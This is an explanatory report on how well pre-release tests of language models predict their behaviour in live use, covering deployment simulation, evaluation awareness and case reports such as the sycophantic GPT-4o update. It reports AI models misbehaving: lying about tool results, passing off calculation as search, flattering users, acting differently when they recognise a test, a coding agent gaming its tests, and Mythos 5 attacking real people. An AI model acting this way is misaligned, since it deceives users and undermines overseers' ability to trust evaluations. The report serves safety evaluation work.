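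Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) would rather repair the benchmarks. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, they argue that researchers can and should check empirically whether a medical benchmark represents the real task. If a benchmark's scores had correctly predicted how several earlier versions of a model performed with patients, a team could reasonably give them some weight in deciding whether to release the next similar version, so "never" is probably too strong. But MedQA clearly has no such record, and building one requires the same trials that Zhang, Jeong and colleagues are asking for.

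The argument about delay is also weaker for experiments with users than for trials of patients' health. Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 conversations in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all. Most of the delay came afterwards, in analysis and publication, and a company testing its own product can skip much of that. It could also use far fewer than the study's 1,298 participants. If only 17 of 50 users named a relevant condition, the true rate would probably lie between 22% and 48%, low enough to reveal a serious problem in a system that scores 95% alone. The insurer could run a test of this size in a week by having 50 customers talk to the assistant and then asking them what they think their policy covers. The test would show whether misunderstandings are common, but not whether they happen less than once in a thousand conversations.

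## Forecasts checked against live use

A company that already runs a chatbot has far more evidence in its logs than a trial with fifty customers can provide. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used ChatGPT's logs to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then counted how often it did after release. Their study provides unusually direct evidence on whether pre-release tests predict a model's behavior in use.

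### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation replays real past conversations, with the candidate model giving the next reply. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply, using software and tools as close as possible to those of the live product.
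3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, old and new. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The insurer could do the same with its assistant. Suppose a customer asked in March whether a burst pipe was covered, got an answer, and then asked about the ruined carpet. The team would keep the conversation through the carpet question and have the new model write the next reply. The simulation ends before the customer reacts. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

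### The design of the study

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concerned honesty, such as inventing a tool's results or hiding uncertainty. GPT-5 did the grading. The researchers made one forecast per behaviour for each of three successive upgrades, 60 in all.

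Two simpler methods served as baselines for the simulation. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these prompts in its system cards. The set covers nine of the 20 behaviours.

For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its forecasts and hypotheses, filing them publicly before it saw the results. It predicted that the simulation would beat both simpler methods and that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. It filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. The team then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The main results come from these later forecasts. The forecasts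 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two errors in its data. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, which suggests the team was honest.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, for example, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7. The individual results for GPT-5.4 vary much more:

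| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The rate more than tripled, and a team relying on the old model's record would have had no warning. For fabricated facts, the method forecast a large fall, but the rate rose.

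Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, where it was common. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something, so a user may think it looked up an answer that it only calculated. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers found in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. In a retrospective check, their automated audit found it in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before releasing the model. But the forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was 21 times too low.

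The simulation was better than the hard prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among behaviours that both methods covered, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three upgrades. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, because no model produced any extremist content in response to them and they therefore could not show a change. That is a real weakness in a test, but it also means that the gap between the two methods comes partly from one behaviour.

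On the 14 changes smaller than 1.5 times, the simulation got the direction right for eight and the hard prompts for nine, which is little better than guessing. Small changes matter less, but a team can't know before release which changes will be small.

Overall, the simulation did not predict significantly better than assuming no change (p = 0.66, where the conventional threshold is below 0.05). It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its misses were large. According to the published rates, using GPT-5.2's figures as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would also have given a median error of about 1.5 times. The simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5 times, but looking only at behaviours that changed puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage.

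The final result against the hard prompts was just significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat it as confirmation because they had corrected the data after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts filed before release did not significantly beat either simpler method. The evidence so far therefore supports using a simulation alongside the old model's live rates to look for large changes and new behaviours, but not relying on a single forecast close to a limit. If the insurer's limit is 0.1% and the simulation gives 0.08%, an ordinary underestimate of 1.5 times would mean a true rate of 0.12%, which is above the limit.

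### Where the errors come from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer samples from its own past conversations and from GPT-5.2's. If GPT-5.4 misbehaves at a different rate in replays of its own conversations than it did live, the simulated environment must differ from the real product. If it misbehaves at different rates on the two samples, people have changed what they ask.

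Differences between the test environment and the live product caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was in the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's own. OpenAI has since fixed this, but the published ChatGPT forecasts do not show how much the fix helps.

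Changes in what people ask had a smaller but not negligible effect. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within a release than between releases. OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from the whole life of each earlier model, and they now think the most recent ones would have been a better guide. Recent conversations would also be useful to an insurer, for example, because customers ask different questions after a storm.

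### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment, which the team usually can't recreate. If the team let an untested model act on the live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and supplied the second model with four aids:

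- the record of the original task, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which harmless commands could really run
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

They then asked a GPT-5.4-based judge to pick the real continuation of a task from a pair in which the other was simulated. Without the aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own past work, its misbehaviour rates were also close to the live ones.

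This is good evidence that the simulated tools look realistic, at least to another GPT-5.4. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because a new model may act differently from the original and need tool responses that were never recorded. The team forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's behavior in live use.

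### A weaker version for outsiders

Only the company that runs a product has its logs. To see how well outsiders could forecast without them, the researchers repeated the ChatGPT simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They replayed 100,000 of these with each new model. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

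In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe a larger analysis with five models, in which 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

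Outsiders also usually can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read and which often shows whether the model knew that a claim was false. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which an insurer might care about more than any other behaviour on the list.

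An adopter with its own logs is better placed than these outsiders. OpenAI excluded business accounts, products built on its models, and conversations with file attachments from the study, so its forecasts are of little use for predicting how a new model will behave in the insurer's assistant. The insurer can replay its own customers' questions if its privacy terms allow it. To measure a failure rate of 0.1%, it also needs far fewer conversations than OpenAI did, because that rate, 100 in 100,000, is higher than most of the rates in the study.

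In all of these checks, the same grader marks the simulated and the live replies, so any kind of misbehaviour it overlooks will be missing from both counts, and the forecast will look accurate. Sheahan and Carroll raise a related worry that an OpenAI model judging models from several companies may be "marking its own homework". Replacing the judge hardly changed the ranking, but the replacement was also an OpenAI model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which staff from the outside research group will work inside OpenAI and study how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception.

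### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Ordinary tests | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, says the transcript is a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
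| The model reasons about who is checking it and how | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the live conversations mistaken for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations looked much like live ones. The detector classed 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the live figures.

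In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own past conversations. A real candidate would continue an older model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out this possibility.

More recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs of one test. A model can consider this without acting on it. During behaviour audits, Anthropic's investigators also examined the model's internal activity, and in 43% of transcripts they connected awareness of the test to a choice the model made. According to cheema, the figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

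A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A fall in stated awareness is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised the test less often, or it may have recognised it without mentioning it.

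Researchers disagree about how a model's awareness of being tested affects the results. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they added it. This suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite at OpenAI, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They gave agents long tasks that included a warning or a restriction, and compared the agents' choices with similar choices in live use. All six models did worse in the tests than in live use.

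Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them that the task was a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did. Naming the wrong objective shifted the results substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and live use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong objective. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of coding speed might ignore a warning it would follow in real work.

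A small outside experiment fits this explanation. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The line reveals what the task tests for as well as that it is a test, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

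Evaluation awareness can also make it unclear why a model has improved. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during a security test in July 2026, AISI and Anthropic investigated and both found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A release team would draw very different conclusions from the two explanations.

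Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, even if the model thought the situation was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the July test and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators not to excuse bad behaviour on the grounds that the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

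If a model could easily have recognised a short safety test, a failure deserves more weight than a pass. Adding prompts of the same kind won't help, because 10,000 recognisable prompts have the same bias as 100. Replaying a few hundred real conversations may give better evidence of ordinary behaviour. This bias is probably smaller for plain questions of fact, such as whether a basic policy covers flood damage, than for tests of how the assistant treats a customer who presses it for a favourable answer. The insurer can check its own test with little effort by mixing the test transcripts with real ones and asking a model to pick out the tests.

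### What past conversations cannot contain

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The methods described earlier for estimating rare failures might make rarer behaviours measurable, but they can't find a failure that no past conversation would provoke.

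New uses pose the same difficulty. If an insurer's next assistant can file claims as well as answer questions, the insurer's logs contain no conversations in which the old one filed a claim. People also change what they ask once they learn that a model has become more capable. OpenAI therefore presents deployment simulation as an addition to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) placed the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

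### Testing on live traffic

The remaining way to learn how a candidate behaves in use is to put it into use, with some control over who meets it first. Teams have four common methods, which expose different people to its mistakes:

| Method | How it works | What it measures | Who can be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The candidate answers copies of live requests, but users see only the current model's replies | Quality, speed and cost on today's requests | Nobody, if the candidate's tools can't change anything |
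| Staged release | A small group gets the candidate first, and the group grows if results stay good | Failures in real conversations, including users' reactions | The early users |
| A/B test | Chance decides which version each user gets | The difference in outcomes between the versions | Users who get the worse version |
| Monitoring | Graders, staff and complaints reveal failures after release | The failure rate in full use, including new uses | Any user, until the team notices and acts |

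Shadow running is similar to deployment simulation but uses today's requests, so it avoids the problem of outdated conversations. Like deployment simulation, it can't show how customers would react to the new model, because they reply to the old model's answers. The company also pays for two answers to every question.

A staged release can begin with a company's own staff. OpenAI did this with a model built for long tasks and paused internal use after incidents. The company turned the failures into new tests, and reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in live use. It gives no figures, but release teams need this kind of link between test results and live use. However, staff and volunteers are not typical users.

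Suppose the insurer's customers ask 10,000 questions a day and the candidate gives a false assurance 1% of the time. A full release would mislead about 100 customers a day. If the insurer sends the candidate only 1% of the questions, the candidate will mislead about one customer a day, but the insurer will need 30 days to collect the 3,000 answers needed to support a claim of 0.1%. At 10% of the questions, collecting them would take three days. Staff who read the answers as they arrive could stop either release at the first few failures, and the slower release gives them more time to do so.

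An A/B test is the best way to find out whether the candidate changes what people do, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable. However, it needs many questions to compare rare failures. To detect a rise in false assurances from 0.1% to 0.2% with the usual 80% power, the insurer would need about 23,500 questions for each version, by the earlier formula for separate samples. If the candidate's rate really is 0.2%, it will give about 47 false assurances during the test, compared with about 23 if the current model had answered the same questions.

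The choice of outcome matters as much as the number of users. Customers may give a high rating to an assistant that wrongly tells them they are insured. They may not complain until they make a claim months later, and by then the assistant will have told many others the same thing. So the insurer can't rely on ratings and complaints, and its staff would have to read a random sample of conversations. If they read 300 a week and find no false assurances, they can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more for that week. Ruling out 0.1% would take ten such weeks, and the model and the customers' questions would have to stay much the same throughout.

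## Case reports: releases that passed their tests and failed in use

Models sometimes fail in live use in ways that every check before release missed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such failures, including which tests they ran and why the results misled them.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the update went through. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and no live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested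 for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress rather than stop a release. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test.

The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that this version, called HH internally, beat a handful of other candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

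The doubts came from staff who had talked to the model, some of whom said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. By both accounts, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave users' reactions more weight than the staff's doubts.

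The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of reply that earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks this weakened the training signal that had limited flattery, because people often like to be agreed with. The A/B test also counted thumbs-ups, so it had the same bias as the training and was unlikely to expose the problem.

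OpenAI finished the launch on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining immediately. ChatGPT told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The restored version had problems too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, including the one now back in use. Company leaders had been receiving strange emails from users since March. An A/B test against the previous version could at best have shown that HH was worse, not that the older version was acceptable.

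OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned a trial phase with volunteers for some releases, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler, a former OpenAI employee, agrees that the company should have had sycophancy tests but asks what they would have shown. The question matters because a test that only checked whether sycophancy had worsened since March would have used an already sycophantic model as its baseline.

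### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's users got worse answers from Claude because of faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

| Fault | Start | What went wrong | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September |
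| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting made unlikely tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed by 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both) | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed from 4 September |

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety tests, performance measures and spot checks by engineers, then releases them to a small "canary" group. These checks missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and completes the task. The token-selection fault also appeared intermittently, depending on what the server had just run and whether debugging tools were switched on.

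The routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. If a model passes 85% of test cases on the right servers and 75% on the wrong ones, a test spread over all live traffic would show a fall of 0.08 percentage points. By the earlier formula for separate samples, detecting that fall takes about 3.1 million cases before the fault and as many after it. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, and about 8,100 cases in each sample would have been enough. But an engineer who tested the two kinds of server separately would need only about 250 cases on each.

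An average over all requests also understates the harm to individual users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual complaints and did not investigate until late in the month. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the routing fault much worse, and engineers did not immediately connect the change to the jump in complaints. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), marks it resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

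Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Adopters have reason to do the same on a small scale, on the platform their product uses. The routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock, and it affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An adopter that tested Claude through Google and then served customers through Anthropic would have had almost no chance of seeing the fault in its tests.

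### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes in the software around the models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded from this account that the complaints were justified and that the models had not caused the problems.

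On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Those results may well have been right, but users said they would rather have the better answers by default and choose the faster setting themselves for simple tasks. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

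The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and internal use by Anthropic's staff. The bug occurred only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments had made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

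On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating complaints, Anthropic removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the length limits had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew them on 20 April. When many tests are run, a drop in one can occur by chance, but that is less likely here because the drop appeared in both models.

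Anthropic plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. During the investigation, Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code and the related code to review, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Would more test cases have helped?

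The failures have four main causes, and a larger test of the same kind would not have prevented most of them:

| Cause | Example | Would more of the same cases have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing measured the failure | Flattery in ChatGPT; resumed sessions in Claude Code | No, the team needed a different test |
| The measure was wrong | Thumbs-ups in ChatGPT's A/B test | No, they would have made the team more confident in the wrong answer |
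| The company overruled the signal | Testers' doubts about HH | No, the warning had already arrived |
| The system changed after testing | Anthropic's server faults | Not before the change; the team had to test again afterwards |

A small test may be enough to catch a failure that no existing test measures. If the old ChatGPT had flattered users on 10% of suitable prompts and the new one on 30%, about 60 prompts for each version would usually have shown the difference. Knowing what to test for is harder. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and the habit grew in later models. No evaluation had flagged it. OpenAI investigated after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a researcher happened to notice the mentions of goblins. The main source was a training reward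 for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nobody could have been expected to test for this word in advance, but a program that compared word frequencies between versions might have found the habit, much as OpenAI's automated audit found calculator hacking.

A team can also measure the right task in the wrong way. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells computer scientist Ion Stoica's story of a coding agent that made a simple database roughly six times faster. The new database passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each answer instead. A few random values would have exposed the fault, but even a million more from the same pattern would not. OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o was less obvious.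 In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its user forum, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Responses that users like today may not be good for them over several months, and a larger A/B test of the same length would not have shown the difference.

The government of Ontario, Canada, approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into medical notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) later examined the approvals. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the suppliers' products were tested on two simulated consultations, and all 20 had problems with accuracy. CP24 (2026) reports that most recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and that the ministry gave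 accuracy a relatively low weight when it scored the suppliers. Two consultations may have been enough to reveal the problem, and although a thousand would have measured the error rate better, the ministry might have approved the same products under the same weights.

Will Falk, a consultant and critic of the audit, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better. His point is reasonable for the scribes doctors can buy now, but it doesn't justify the original approvals. The audit's test results also don't show how often doctors failed to correct a wrong note, or whether any patient was harmed.

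The word limit in Claude Code is the failure that more testing before release would most likely have caught, since a broader set of tests caught it four days later. Anthropic does not say whether the broader set caught the problem because it had more cases or different tasks. The number of cases could have mattered, since detecting a three-point difference took about 870 shared cases in the earlier example, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

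### The limits of case reports

These accounts explain how particular failures happened, but not how common each cause is. Releases that go well rarely get a report, so no one can calculate what share of releases fail after passing their tests. The same gap makes it hard to judge the testers' impressions of HH. They were right that time, but OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year and has not published what its testers thought of the others. If testers often have doubts about good models, letting those doubts block a launch will delay many good releases.

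Tests can also fail a model that would have worked in use, and that error leaves even less evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Because the public never used the model, there is no record of failures in use to compare with its test results.

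The company responsible usually writes the report and decides how much to admit. Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update as "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second. Even the second doesn't mention the Slack channel on sycophancy, which the public knows about only because employees talked to reporters. Anthropic is frank about its engineering mistakes in its post-mortems, but outsiders can't check the figures for affected traffic.

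Companies also tend to write up failures that users can see. Absurd flattery and Thai characters in an English answer are obvious, and people posted examples online within days. If a model wrongly tells a customer that their policy covers floods, the customer may not find out until they make a claim, and the insurer might never connect the dispute to the release that caused it.

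## What a minimal adequate evaluation contains

The releases that failed had passed many tests, so a useful minimum evaluation has to specify the kinds of evidence a team collects as well as the number of test cases. Several organisations have published standards for parts of this work, but most do not cover the release decision.

### Existing proposals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers only automated benchmarks, from choosing them to reporting the results. NIST accepts that such tests can't meet every objective, but thinks they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at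 Princeton University, asks NIST to treat reliability as an objective separate from capability.

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union built on the draft in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), their guide for outside testers, advises testers to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, run each item several times, check model graders against human graders, and calculate how many items they need. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no advice on what score is good enough for release.

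STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, so far only in chemistry and biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. To meet them, developers report, for example, how many runs they did and which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can meet all the criteria with a poor test if it describes the test fully.

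The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent testing organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced plans to release a standard for independent evaluations at the network's launch event. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the standard, AEF-1, covers independence, access and transparency. The standard matters to a developer that relies on outside testers, but much less to an office testing its own assistant.

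The guidance closest to a release rule comes from work on systematic reviews, where researchers may have to screen thousands of papers and some now let a language model discard the irrelevant ones. If the model discards a relevant paper, the review may lose that evidence for good. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed one case with 9,695 papers, 515 of them relevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 94.4%, but discarded 63.3% of the relevant papers. GPT-4o was 81.7% accurate but discarded only 5.8% of them. It also kept 1,743 irrelevant papers for people to read, compared with Claude's 213, but a reviewer would usually accept that extra work.

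Madeyski and colleagues want a team that plans to use a model in this way to first set the largest share of relevant papers it will accept losing. The team then estimates the loss from a random sample, with a confidence interval. If the loss exceeds the limit, the team changes the system or returns the work to people. People also handle any papers the model can't classify.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists six things a report should describe: the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the methods used to get the model's best performance, and the checks on the result. The proposals overlap as follows:

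| Requirement | International Network | McCaslin and colleagues | Madeyski and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identify the system tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare a model grader with people | Yes | Report whether it happened | People's decisions are the answer key | Not listed |
| Report uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
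| Set a pass mark in advance | No | Report which results would settle the question | Yes | No |
| Say what happens after a failure | No | No | Yes | No |

The sources agree on how to describe a test, but only the screening guidance has a full rule for acting on the result. The International Network also leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice and what evaluators with few resources should do first.

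### Ten components and the evidence for them

A minimum for release therefore has to combine good measurement with rules for the decision. The evidence supports some components much better than others:

| Component | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Written use and list of intolerable failures | OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when GPT-4o flattered its users | Clear cases, but no comparison between teams |
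| Thresholds fixed in advance | Repeated attempts make a bad system more likely to pass | Strong, from statistical theory |
| Random sample of real or realistic cases | Replayed ChatGPT conversations forecast most rates fairly closely, with some large misses | Strong theory, one large check against live use |
| Separate set for rare, severe failures | A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a kind of question that makes up 1% of use | Strong arithmetic, but the team must know what to look for |
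| Repeated runs | Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single audit attempts but only 44% of sets of eight | Strong |
| Checked grader | One model grader recognised about a fifth of failure patterns | Strong |
| Test of the whole system as served | Anthropic's routing fault affected some platforms far more than others | Strong |
| Test with users, where people interpret the output | Chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, their users in about 34% | Strong in medicine, thinner elsewhere |
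| Named decision-maker | Testers' doubts about GPT-4o did not stop its release | Weak, from case reports and interviews |
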